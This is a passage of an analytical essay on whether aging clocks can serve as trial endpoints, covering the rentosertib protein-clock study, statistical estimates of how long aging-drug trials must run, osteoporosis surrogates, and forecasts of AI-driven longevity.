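Sehgal and colleagues did not compare changes in the clocks with later illness or death in any of the 51 studies. The standard information in the database is age, sex, the time between samples and similar details. The study shows which clocks respond to treatment, but without data on later outcomes it can't show whether any clock is a valid surrogate. It also doesn't establish how large a change would matter to a patient, which Sehgal and colleagues call a key barrier to using clocks as surrogates. Some of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, a company that runs clinical methylation tests and supplied part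 of the data.

### Rentosertib and six protein clocks

Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. In September 2026, *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* reported how the drug affected six aging clocks based on blood proteins. The paper's corresponding author, Alex Zhavoronkov, is the founder and co-chief executive of Insilico, which would profit from the drug.

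The 12-week trial had 71 participants, who took either a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The clock analysis included the 42 who completed the trial, gave their exact age and agreed to the protein research. There were 11 people in each of three groups and nine in the fourth. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, a laboratory measured 2,841 proteins in blood taken at the start and after two, four and 12 weeks.

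The largest change came at week 4 in the group taking 30 mg of rentosertib twice a day. Clocks trained to predict calendar age put these patients 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected, but the effect had partly faded by week 12. Of the 54 comparisons across six clocks, three doses and three time points, 21 were statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the analysis many times with patients randomly shuffled between groups, they found an average of only 0.15 significant results, so the drug almost certainly changed something that the clocks measure.

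Company executives made much stronger claims in public. Zhavoronkov talked about the value of a drug that could "add 3 years to everyone's life", although a clock reading three years younger does not mean that a person will live three years longer. The other co-chief executive, Feng Ren, said that "we might have a chance to stop biological aging" (Vincent, 2026, *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*). Insilico's shares had risen 11% since it announced the results.

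The claims in the paper itself are far more cautious, largely because of its reviewers. Their published comments show that the researchers removed or weakened claims about aging and presented the study as a template for measuring clocks in disease trials. One reviewer concluded that the researchers had met the objections "mainly by backtracking on their claims".

### A treated lung or slower aging

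Pulmonary fibrosis changes many of the same blood proteins as aging does. When the trial began, the clocks' typical errors ranged from 5 to 16 years, which the researchers attribute to the disease. If the disease added ten years to a patient's reading, a drug that removed a third of this effect would lower the reading by 3.3 years, about as much as it fell in the trial, but would do nothing for a healthy person.

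The researchers had some evidence against this explanation. Changes in the clocks were only weakly correlated with changes in lung capacity. Lung capacity improved most in the group taking 60 mg once a day, which gained 98 milliliters while the placebo group lost 20, but the clocks changed more consistently in the group taking 30 mg twice a day. If the clocks were responding only to healthier lungs, one might expect the clocks and lung capacity to improve together.

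A reviewer replied that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of the disease, since a drug could reduce inflammation throughout the body without changing how much air a patient can breathe out. With about ten people in a group, the mismatch could also be noise. Both replies are convincing. The researchers had also argued that rentosertib affected more clock proteins than known fibrosis markers, but they dropped this argument after the reviewer pointed out that it was circular, because proteins that change with age often change with illness too.

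They kept a comparison with UK Biobank data. Proteins tended to change in the opposite direction to normal aging in the group taking 30 mg twice a day, and in the same direction as normal aging in the placebo group. This would be expected if the drug slowed aging, but also if it relieved a disease that makes the blood look older.

The timing is also hard to explain if the clocks measured accumulated damage, because patients would have lost about three years of it in four weeks and then regained some while still in treatment. The researchers found that only 5–9% of the changes in individual proteins were temporary, and they suggest the clocks' design made the effect appear to fade. If so, the same design could have exaggerated the improvement at week 4.

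Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said he found the agreement between the six clocks more convincing than the size of the effect, because the models share neither features nor training data. But a reviewer had written that the clocks share many input proteins and were trained on similar outcomes. Even fully independent clocks would agree if treating the lungs changed the blood in ways that lowered every clock's age estimate.

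Further experiments could separate the two explanations. One could compare rentosertib with nintedanib, an approved drug for the same disease. If nintedanib lowered the clocks' age estimates as much for the same benefit to the lungs, treating the disease would probably explain the result. The researchers looked for suitable protein data on other fibrosis drugs but found very little. A more direct test would be to give rentosertib to people without lung disease. However, seven patients stopped taking it because of liver toxicity, and healthy people have less reason to accept that risk. A phase 3 trial began in July, but it will test whether the drug helps the lungs, not whether it slows aging.

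### Whether AI could validate a clock

More capable AI could very probably design better clocks than these. Validating one without outcome data is much harder, because it requires knowing how a drug's effect on the clock relates to its effect on strokes and deaths. If nobody has recorded these outcomes in treated people, an AI system has to infer the relationship from genetics, animal experiments or a theory of how the drug works.

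Such evidence can give much more reason to trust one clock than another. It could, for instance, give an AI system good reason to leave CRP out. But early attempts to build clocks from likely causes of aging have had mixed results. One such clock, CausAge, did not respond to any of the four treatments for which Johnson and Sinclair found results. Another project produced one clock for harmful methylation changes and one for protective changes. In TranslAGE, most interventions lowered both scores, whereas a good treatment might be expected to lower the harmful score and raise the protective one.

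A plausible theory can also be wrong, as the cardiologists' theory about extra heartbeats was. An AI system that knew pharmacology very well might have foreseen that encainide and flecainide were dangerous, but its users would still have needed a reason to believe its prediction.

Testing more candidate clocks can also make the results less reliable when outcome data are scarce. If an AI system tested a million unrelated candidate clocks against the same five trials, about 50,000 would reach a correlation of 0.8 by chance. With twenty trials, about 11 would. The system would have to test its highest-scoring clocks on trials not used in the search, and very few suitable trials are currently available for that.

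AI could help most by speeding up work like the FAST initiative's, which aims to test stored samples from completed trials. It could search for more studies that recorded deaths and still have frozen blood, reconcile their different ways of recording data and work out which samples to measure first. Look AHEAD, a long trial of diet and exercise, is a promising kind of study for this. At a public meeting in May 2026, the aging researcher Stephen Kritchevsky said its program had changed an index of participants' accumulated health problems during the first eight years, and the effect had lasted for another eight. If enough early blood samples survive, researchers could test whether changes in clock readings predicted those later results.

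Even a very capable system will probably have trouble getting permission to use samples and data. The rules of the rentosertib trial didn't allow its researchers to run further tests on their own participants' samples. Companies also have little reason to share data with competitors, and Lisa Yanoff, an FDA official, warned at the May meeting that such sharing is difficult in practice.

### What regulators accept

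The FDA has two grades of surrogate endpoint. A validated surrogate can support full approval of a drug. A surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support earlier approval of a drug for a serious condition, but the company normally has to confirm the benefit afterward. No biomarker of aging had reached either grade by May 2026, when Steven Kozlowski, chief scientist in the FDA commissioner's office, spoke at a meeting summarized in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026). The FDA also has no established route for approving a drug to treat aging itself. The Next Web notes that no medicines regulator licenses drugs based on a change in protein age.

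A company can still measure a clock in a trial to explore how a drug works or to help choose a dose. A developer who wants the clock accepted for a more important purpose, such as replacing an outcome, can apply to the FDA's biomarker qualification program. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* describes a process that starts with a letter of intent, which the agency reviews for up to three months, followed by a detailed plan. Progress has been slow enough to prompt calls for reform. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, blamed part of the wider problem on nobody being in charge of developing biomarkers. But the FDA did accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis in December 2025, according to Moser (2026), in *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue*.

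At the May meeting, FDA officials preferred to test aging drugs with measures of how people feel and function, such as strength, walking and memory. Justin Penzenstadler, of the agency's drug division, said these need "much less validation" than biomarkers. These measures are also less vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a drug that helps a 75-year-old walk farther has benefited the patient whether or not it has slowed aging.

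But functional tests have problems too. David Glass of the drug company Regeneron criticized the six-minute walk test as noisy and dependent on motivation. Most healthy 50-year-olds already walk well, so it might take years for an effective drug to make a measurable difference in a trial.

Some researchers favor a broader measure called intrinsic capacity, which covers movement, thinking, the senses, mood and vitality. It predicts death and dependence on care, according to data presented at the meeting. But experts brought together by ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, did not consider it ready to be a validated surrogate or a universal main endpoint. ARPA-H has committed up to $144 million to seven teams for work that includes finding early measurements that predict later outcomes and respond to treatment.

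At the meeting, Evan Mills of the protein-measurement company Olink asked whether regulators could eventually accept a score that an AI system calculates from many markers, a question that would apply to a clock built by AI. FDA officials did not answer, but they encouraged companies to bring specific proposals.

Even if the FDA accepted such a score, it would still have to judge safety. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, said that being "well-tolerated" is not enough for a drug that healthy people may take for many years. A clock might show a benefit after one year, but a one-year trial cannot detect harm that takes ten years to appear.

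## How long a trial of an aging treatment must run

Without an accepted surrogate endpoint, a trial of an aging drug has to count deaths, diseases or disabilities. Amodei thinks more effective drugs would make such trials much shorter. In his view, trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell a small benefit from chance. A typical new cancer drug adds a few months of life. The COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorized them in nine months. He thinks two months would arguably have been enough, and he expects excellent drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

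Amodei's one-year figure for trials comes from his essay. Teslo quotes him as predicting it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but in the transcript Patel said "suppose it takes a year". Amodei said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

### How many deaths a trial needs

Suppose half the participants take a drug and the other half take a placebo. The number of deaths needed to detect the drug's effect is approximately

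D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio for death, treated group against placebo group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Statisticians call this Schoenfeld's formula, and *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses it to plan a heart trial.

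The formula gives about 630 deaths for a hazard ratio of 0.8, close to the 632 in *An approach to trial design and analysis*. It gives about 65 for a hazard ratio of 0.5. The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula, because people who survive the trial add little information.

If 2% of the placebo group die each year, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 1.6% of the treated group do, for an average of 1.8% across the two groups. At that rate, observing 630 deaths takes about 35,000 person-years, which could mean following 10,000 people for three and a half years or 7,300 people for five. With a hazard ratio of 0.5, a trial could get a result from 10,000 people in about five months or from 900 people in five years.

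Detecting the effect of a drug that halves the death rate takes about a tenth as many deaths as detecting the effect of one that cuts it by a fifth, which supports Amodei. But a trial's length also depends on how often people die. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* describes a planned trial in tuberculous meningitis, an infection expected to kill about 40% of patients on standard treatment within nine months. To detect a hazard ratio of 0.7, the trial needed 247 deaths, and its designers expected that many among 706 patients in those nine months. At 2% annual mortality, the same nine-month trial would need about 19,000 people.

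### Why the COVID vaccine trials were fast

The Pfizer-BioNTech trial randomly assigned about 43,500 people to a vaccine or a placebo. In the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group developed COVID, a reduction of 95%. According to the formula, about four cases would be enough to detect an effect that large. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, and the trial had to show efficacy above 30%, not just above zero. Even so, an effect this large takes very few cases to detect.

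The trial also benefited because COVID was common and the vaccine worked quickly. People in the placebo group were catching COVID at a rate of about 7% a year, and the vaccine began to protect people about 12 days after the first dose. A trial of an aging drug that only slowed decline in healthy 50-year-olds would have neither advantage.

Much of the remaining wait was for safety data. The FDA wanted at least half of the vaccinated participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked at the agency, explained why in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harms from vaccines generally start within six weeks, and the FDA wanted time to observe and evaluate them. For full approval, it generally requires at least six months of safety data.

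Amodei's two months would not leave room for this follow-up, even without counting the three weeks between doses. Regulators could have accepted less safety evidence because people were dying of COVID, and perhaps they should have, but that would have meant taking more risk. A more effective vaccine would not have made harms appear any sooner. The nine months also ended in an emergency authorization, and the Pfizer vaccine did not receive full approval until August 2021, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

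### Slowing aging and reversing it

The formula assumes that a drug lowers the death rate by the same proportion throughout the trial. A drug that slows aging wouldn't, because the people taking it would start treatment biologically as old as everyone else.

Human death rates double about every eight years of adult life. Suppose a drug slows aging by 20%, so that people taking it age eight years in every ten. After t years they are 0.2t years younger biologically than the placebo group, and

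HR = 2^(−0.2t/8)

This gives a hazard ratio of 0.95 after three years and 0.84 after ten. A drug that instead made people biologically ten years younger would immediately give a ratio of 2^(−10/8), or 0.42.

These figures understate the difference in trial size because a trial counts deaths from the beginning, when a drug that slows aging has had almost no effect. The average hazard ratio over a three-year trial is therefore about 0.97. The table shows roughly how many people each trial would need if everyone started at 70 with a 2% annual risk of death that doubled every eight years.

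| Length of trial | People needed if the drug slows aging by 20% | People needed if the drug reverses aging by ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 million | 2,800 |
| 3 years | 670,000 | 880 |
| 5 years | 130,000 | 490 |
| 10 years | 14,000 | 210 |

These calculations assume that the drug works fully from the first day, that everyone keeps taking it, and that the risk of death depends only on biological age. They also assume that people whose aging has been reversed age at the normal rate afterward.

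If 2% of people die each year at age 70, and the death rate doubles every eight years of age, then about 0.35% die each year at 50. In 50-year-olds, the ten-year trial of the drug that slows aging would therefore need about 64,000 people, and the one-year trial of the drug that reverses aging would need about 16,000.

A better drug shortens these trials by very different amounts. The formula requires the number of deaths multiplied by (ln HR)² to reach a fixed value. The number of deaths grows roughly with the number of participants N and the length of the trial T. If a drug reverses aging by R years, ln HR depends only on R, so

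N × T × R² = constant

If a drug slows aging by a fraction s, ln HR also grows with time, so

N × T × (s × T)² = constant

With the same number of participants, doubling R therefore cuts the length of the trial by 75%, while doubling s cuts it by only about 37%. Doubling s helps less because even a strong drug that slows aging needs time to produce a difference.

In a trial with 14,000 people aged 70, a drug that slowed aging by 20% would need ten years to show a clear reduction in deaths, and one that slowed it by 40% would need about six and a half years. Even a drug that stopped aging completely would need nearly four years. A drug that reversed aging by five years would need about nine months, and one that reversed it by ten years would need about two and a half months.

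Amodei's argument therefore works well for rejuvenation but much less well for drugs that slow aging. The rejuvenation case also assumes a drug that would be hard to make. A ten-year reduction on an aging clock wouldn't justify using 0.42 in the formula, because nobody has shown that lowering a clock lowers the death rate by the corresponding amount.

Some evidence supports treating biological age like calendar age. *A mathematical model that predicts human biological age from physiological traits* found that death rates in UK Biobank doubled every 7.7 years. Among people of the same calendar age, each extra year of age predicted by the model raised the risk of death almost as much as an extra calendar year. But these were differences between untreated people. A drug that rejuvenated someone's cells might leave a scarred heart or a growing tumor in place, and the death rate would then fall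 more slowly than in the calculation.

Real drugs may not fit either column of the table. *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice* (de Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) examined 30 genetic changes that reportedly extend life in mice, and found evidence of a slower rise in death rates with age for only two. Some of the studies may have been too small to detect a slower rise. But if most treatments lower death rates by a similar proportion at every age, trials could be shorter than those listed in the table for a drug that slows aging.

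Researchers have traditionally taken a slower rise in the death rate with age as the sign of slower aging. Zhang and Gems (2026) dispute this in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*. They found that the slower rise came from long-lived worms spending more time in poor health, and that a lower overall death rate was a better sign of extra healthy life. Whichever interpretation is right, the length of a human trial depends on how the hazard ratio changes over time.

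Counting diseases as well as deaths would produce results sooner. The rates of cancer and stroke also double about every eight years after the age of 40, according to *Hacking Aging* (Fedichev, 2018). The designers of TAME, a proposed trial of metformin, chose to count deaths together with heart disease, stroke, most cancers and cognitive decline. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAME would need to follow 3,000 people for five years to detect a 20% reduction in these events.

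By the formula, about 630 of the 3,000 participants, or about one in five, would need to have one of these events. That is plausible for older people, but a 20% reduction is very ambitious for a drug that works only by slowing aging. If disease rates double every eight years, such a drug would have to stop aging almost completely to average a 20% reduction over five years. Metformin could still succeed by preventing particular diseases more directly, as blood pressure drugs prevent strokes. A positive result would therefore be good news for patients, but it wouldn't by itself show that metformin slows aging.

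### The case of osteoporosis

Teslo's main evidence that good drugs can still need long trials comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have a reliable rat model of the disease, which they create by removing the animals' ovaries. Partly because of this model, 83.7% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The FDA (2025) puts their length at two to five years.

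These trials are long because few participants break a bone in any given year, even among people at high risk. They clearly support Teslo's distinction between a drug's chance of success and how long its trial takes. They are weaker evidence against Amodei, because his argument is about drugs with large effects, and a drug that reliably works may still have only a moderate effect.

*Proxy Praxis*, a series from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a warning from Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopedics, that partly effective drugs were making it harder to test better ones. Suppose an old drug prevents 50% of fractures and a new one prevents 60%. A trial of the new drug against a placebo would need about 37 fractures, since the hazard ratio is 0.4. A trial against the old drug would need about 630, since the hazard ratio is 0.8, and people on the old drug break bones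 only half as often as people on a placebo. If the first aging drug succeeds, trials of the second could face the same problem.

Bouxsein helped found a project called SABRE to make the trials smaller by using bone density as a surrogate for fractures. The project began in 2013, and the FDA qualified the surrogate on December 19, 2025, so Teslo's figure of 12 years is correct. But companies had already recorded both density and fractures in their trials, so nobody had to wait for new patients to break bones.

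The SABRE researchers spent about five years finding and analyzing these data. They collected results on 160,000 patients in 52 randomized trials from about 15 companies, according to UCSF, where project co-leader Dennis Black works. Some datasets had changed owners, and each transfer could require legal negotiations. The researchers had other jobs and a total budget of about $2 million. Black told IFP that more staff would have sped up the work.

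The formal process with the FDA took seven more years, starting with a letter in 2018. The researchers submitted their full application in November 2023, according to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, or ASBMR (2023). ASBMR (2024) announced that the agency would rule within ten months of March 2024, but the decision came almost a year late. In July 2025, before that decision, the FDA allowed one company, EnteraBio, to use bone density in its main trial, according to IFP.

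Capable AI could have saved much of this time, although companies would still have had to agree to share their data. For aging, the harder problem is that there aren't 52 completed trials to collect. Kritchevsky and colleagues think a surrogate for aging is unlikely to emerge until a randomized trial has shown that some treatment produces a clinical benefit. If they are right, at least one long trial would have to come first.

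The new surrogate will make osteoporosis trials much smaller, but not always much shorter. IFP estimates that they will need 500 to 1,000 people and less than 18 months. However, the FDA qualified the change in hip bone density after 24 months, so a trial that uses this measurement will take at least two years.

### Harms that appear late

A smaller trial can also miss harm. Merck tested an osteoporosis drug called odanacatib in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its effectiveness goals, but Merck abandoned it after a further safety analysis found an increased risk of stroke.

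A trial designed around bone density would probably have missed the increase in strokes. Suppose 0.5% of untreated women have a stroke each year and a drug raises that rate by 40%. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 280 strokes, but a two-year trial with 1,000 women would record about 12.

For a rare harm that almost never occurs without the drug, even one case can be a warning. The chance of seeing at least one is

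P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of treated people and p is each person's chance of suffering the harm during the trial. If p is 1 in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 treated people has a 39% chance of seeing a case, and one with 30,000 has a 95% chance. Adding participants therefore reveals rare harms sooner.

But p depends on the length of the trial. If a drug causes a cancer that takes at least ten years to appear, p and P are both zero in a five-year trial, whether it has a thousand participants or a hundred million. AI might predict such a harm from the drug's mechanism or from animal experiments, and that could be an excellent reason not to start a trial. If AI doesn't predict a harm, that is weaker evidence that the drug is safe, especially if it is a new kind of drug.

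The same limit applies to how long a benefit lasts. When the FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine, nobody had data from more than two months after vaccination. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* later reported 91.3% efficacy over six months. Researchers had followed people in trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix for a median of more than three years, according to Krause and Gruber.

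A very effective drug can make late harms harder to study. Once a drug clearly saves lives, it is hard to justify keeping the comparison group on a placebo for another decade. Krause and Gruber wanted the COVID vaccine trials to keep their placebo groups after authorization for as long as feasible, but many participants would understandably want the vaccine. If everyone on placebo in an aging trial switches to the drug after two years, researchers lose the best way to find out whether it causes dementia after ten.

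Regulators can approve a drug before ruling out every possible late harm. An 85-year-old with severe heart failure might reasonably accept an unknown risk ten years away, while a healthy 50-year-old has much more to lose. Approval could begin with older or sicker people and widen as evidence accumulates. Old drugs such as metformin also have an advantage, because millions of people have already taken them for years.

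### What AI can shorten

AI can speed up the work that supports a trial. Teslo's examples are drafting regulatory documents, choosing clinics, matching patients to trials and managing data. She expects small savings without regulatory reform, but this is her judgment rather than a measurement, and AI systems are quickly getting better at this kind of work.

Faster recruitment could shorten trials substantially. The heart trial in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* recruits people over three years and then continues for one more, so participants have an average of two and a half years of follow-up. If everyone could join on the first day, the trial would reach the same average in two and a half years instead of four. Saving a year and a half would also help a ten-year trial of a drug that slows aging, but it would matter less.

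Recruiting more people also shortens a trial, but how much again depends on the drug. By the equations above, doubling the number of participants halves the trial's length if the drug reverses aging, but cuts it by only about a fifth if the drug slows aging. Choosing people eight years older has a similar effect because it doubles the death rate, but the drug may work differently in them.

Better analysis can help too. The usual statistical test gives every death equal weight, although early deaths reveal little about a drug whose effect builds up slowly. Giving later deaths more weight would reduce the number of deaths needed by about a quarter, which would shorten a ten-year trial with the same number of participants by less than a year. Digital twins could also reduce the number of participants needed, but they wouldn't make the drug act faster.

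Some delays come from rules rather than biology. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the national regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that clinics there begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. This speeds up small early trials but doesn't shorten the years of follow-up in a late one. Regulators can also let a trial stop early when the benefit is overwhelming.

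Amodei told Patel that AI could discover drugs so quickly that they jam the approval process, part of which was "designed around an era of drugs that barely work". He may well be right that regulators could review an obviously effective drug with much less paperwork. Nathan Price, an aging researcher at the Buck Institute, similarly says in The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* (2026) that AI is rapidly improving researchers' ability to search the literature and personalize treatment, while their capacity to run safety trials is not growing exponentially.

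Suppose a trial takes one year to plan and approve, two years to recruit, five years of follow-up after the last person joins, and one year to analyze and review, or nine years in total. If AI halved the time for every step except the follow-up, the trial would take seven years, and if it reduced the time for those steps to zero, the trial would still take five.

Follow-up is hard to shorten, so it helps to start a trial early. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a review from August 2026, still describes TAME as planned, now to run for six years with more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 80. Better software could help its organizers recruit participants and analyze the data faster, but it can't recover the years of follow-up they would already have if the trial had started earlier.

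## Forecasts of how quickly AI could defeat aging

A drug that slows aging by 20% might need a ten-year trial. Anyone who expects AI to defeat aging by the early 2030s must therefore expect a much stronger drug, expect researchers to accept evidence other than deaths, or mean something less than proof. It is often hard to tell which, because "defeating aging" can refer to any of four milestones:

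1. A treatment that slows or reverses aging exists.
2. Early evidence, such as a change in an aging clock, suggests that it works.
3. Researchers prove that it extends life.
4. The life expectancy of a whole population rises.

The first milestone can pass without anyone knowing. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026) reports that in April 2026, an ophthalmologist in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man with advanced glaucoma. Its developers hope it will make old cells behave like young ones. ER-100 may turn out to be an early treatment for aging, but an eye injection can't show whether it would help the rest of the body.

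The fourth milestone usually refers to period life expectancy, which is roughly how long babies born today would live on average if today's death rates never changed. The longevity researcher S. Jay Olshansky explains this measure in AFAR's webinar *How Realistic is a 100 year life*. A cure for aging discovered tomorrow would not raise period life expectancy until so many people had taken it that death rates fell.

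The milestones can also come out of order. If tens of millions of people took a good drug while its trial was still running, life expectancy might rise before the trial ended.

### Amodei's compressed century

In October 2024, Amodei predicted that "powerful AI" would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, including a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, can direct laboratory experiments and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the medical advances between about 2031 and 2036. In June 2026, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving at its usual rate for another year or two, which would put the advances between about 2032 and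 2038.

Dario Amodei's more recent predictions are about diseases. In September he said AI could help cure most of them within five to ten years, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). He made a similar prediction in November in a video for investors, which TechSpot described in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so he had a financial reason to sound optimistic, although he had been saying much the same for two years.

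Curing diseases would do less for lifespan than one might expect. Because death rates double about every eight years of adult life, cutting them to a fraction f of their present level at every age adds roughly

8 × log₂(1/f) years

to life expectancy. If cancer causes a fifth of deaths at every age, curing it completely leaves f = 0.8 and adds about 2.6 years. Most of the people saved would be old, and would soon die of something else.

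Amodei has separate reasons for thinking that lifespan could double. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a drug could make a human do so. He also calls another doubling "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century.

This last argument is weak. As Amodei acknowledges, much of that rise came from preventing childhood deaths, a gain that can't be repeated. US life expectancy rose by only about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. At that pace, 50 to 100 years of progress would add 8 to 17 years, not 75. Amodei could still be right if AI-driven biology produces treatments unlike those of the past 80 years,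 but then the forecast depends on those treatments, not on the trend.

He assumes that drugs will have large effects and that researchers will find a biomarker they can trust, so a drug would take about a year to test and scientists would get "a few tries" before the window ends. But nobody could observe a doubled lifespan by then, since someone who is 50 in 2036 won't turn 150 until 2136. His lifespan forecast is therefore mainly about the first milestone, perhaps with some evidence for the second.

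### Escape velocity

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes, around 2032, according to Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. A Ukrainian article, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), gives his date as 2029 and adds that Olshansky disagrees with him. Kurzweil says research already gives people back about four months for each year they live. US life expectancy has risen by an average of about two months per year since 1946.

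Kurzweil expects computer models to take over much of the work that biologists now do in long physical experiments. Of all the forecasters here, he comes closest to assuming that data on human outcomes are unnecessary. Existing simulators don't justify that assumption. HealthFormer, for example, predicted only a little over half of the weight loss that high-dose semaglutide caused in a trial, and weight is much easier to predict than lifespan.

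Researchers could use death records to test Kurzweil's prediction fairly soon. A person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age. To cancel this out, the death rate at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year, so that a 71-year-old next year had the same risk as a 70-year-old this year. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If Kurzweil is right, the 8% annual fall should be visible in the 2030s, at least among people who get the best treatments. These people tend to be richer and healthier to begin with, so researchers would have to adjust for that.

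The immunologist Derya Unutmaz is similarly optimistic. The FoundMyFitness podcast episode *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* covers his reasons for thinking that the next ten years may add 50 years to a person's life. Nobody can observe 50 extra years of life within ten years, so he must be assuming either treatments with very large effects or a series of treatments that each keep people alive until the next. One piece of evidence is that AI-designed proteins have improved markers of cellular rejuvenation in the laboratory, which is progress toward the second milestone in cells but not yet in people. According to the episode's summary, predicting a disease years ahead doesn't prove that early treatment will work.

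In December 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promised a meeting of longevity clinics that the wish for much longer life would begin to come true within a decade. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) quotes him as calling aging "either a hardware problem or a software problem". Diamandis co-founded Fountain Life, a clinic company. Many longevity clinics offer treatments that no trial has shown to extend life, so their business relies on customers who will buy without that evidence.

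The philosopher Nick Bostrom has mentioned much larger numbers, but they don't indicate how soon aging will be defeated. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports his estimate that average life expectancy would be 1,200 to 1,400 years if nobody died of aging. Such figures assume that the risk of death stays at m per year forever, which makes average life expectancy 1/m years. An average of 1,400 years therefore corresponds to one death a year among 1,400 people.

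### Forecasters who expect proof to be slow

Alex Zhavoronkov of Insilico told The Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that it was "absolute nonsense" to think AI had brought us close to doubling lifespan. Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes That Its AI-Discovered Fibrosis Drug Can Reverse*, also quotes him as saying that no drug has been clinically proven to extend life. He presumably means that no drug has been proven to lengthen healthy people's lives by slowing aging, which is correct. Taken literally, the claim is false, since antibiotics and HIV drugs have saved many millions of people.

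Zhavoronkov thinks that in the most optimistic scenario, a drug could turn back a person's biological clock within the next decade or so. He expects that rentosertib, for which the largest fall on any clock was six years, will need "a decade to prove that it's anti-aging", if regulators approve it at all. So he expects the second milestone before the third, and assumes that a clock reading won't be accepted as proof.

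His caution is notable because Insilico would profit if people believed that rentosertib slows aging. But a company with a drug in a phase 3 trial also benefits if people believe that software isn't enough and that somebody has to run trials. He isn't skeptical of AI in general. He has argued that radically longer lives would require AI, noting at a conference that people who had optimized their diet, exercise and sleep "still aged, got diseases, and died" (Hetzner, 2024). He can consistently believe that AI is necessary and that the proof will be slow.

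Other skeptics also distinguish discovery from proof but don't give a date. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that AI may make it much easier to find a promising molecule but "does little to shorten" the work of proving that it helps patients. The article also predicts that companies will press for smaller trials, or in some cases no traditional trial of effectiveness. Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research, likewise sees clinical data as the remaining source of delay.

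Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will be held back on questions "that require us to generate data that we can't scale". He has a commercial interest too, because his company tests many potential therapies at once in living animals, and the resulting data are worth more if AI can't do without them. His point still applies to aging, since data on human lifespans are extremely hard to scale.

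The skeptics' argument applies less to drugs that reverse aging, because a trial could detect a large reversal within a year or so.

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records, and members of the public. In June and July 2026 it asked them to predict US life expectancy, now 79, under different assumptions about how fast AI improves by 2030. The experts' median forecast for 2100 is 85 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

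The second forecast is optimistic by ordinary standards but modest next to Amodei's. This median expert forecast implies that, with rapid AI progress, life expectancy would rise by 16 years between 2023 and 2100, only slightly more than the 13 years gained over the previous 77.

These answers are about the fourth milestone, so they don't show when the experts expect an aging treatment to exist. Many thought the gains would depend on income. Some pointed out that the US could gain years just by catching up with Monaco and San Marino, without any new drug. A median also doesn't reflect unlikely but extreme possibilities. An expert who saw a 20% chance of a cure for aging could still reasonably give 95 as the most likely figure.

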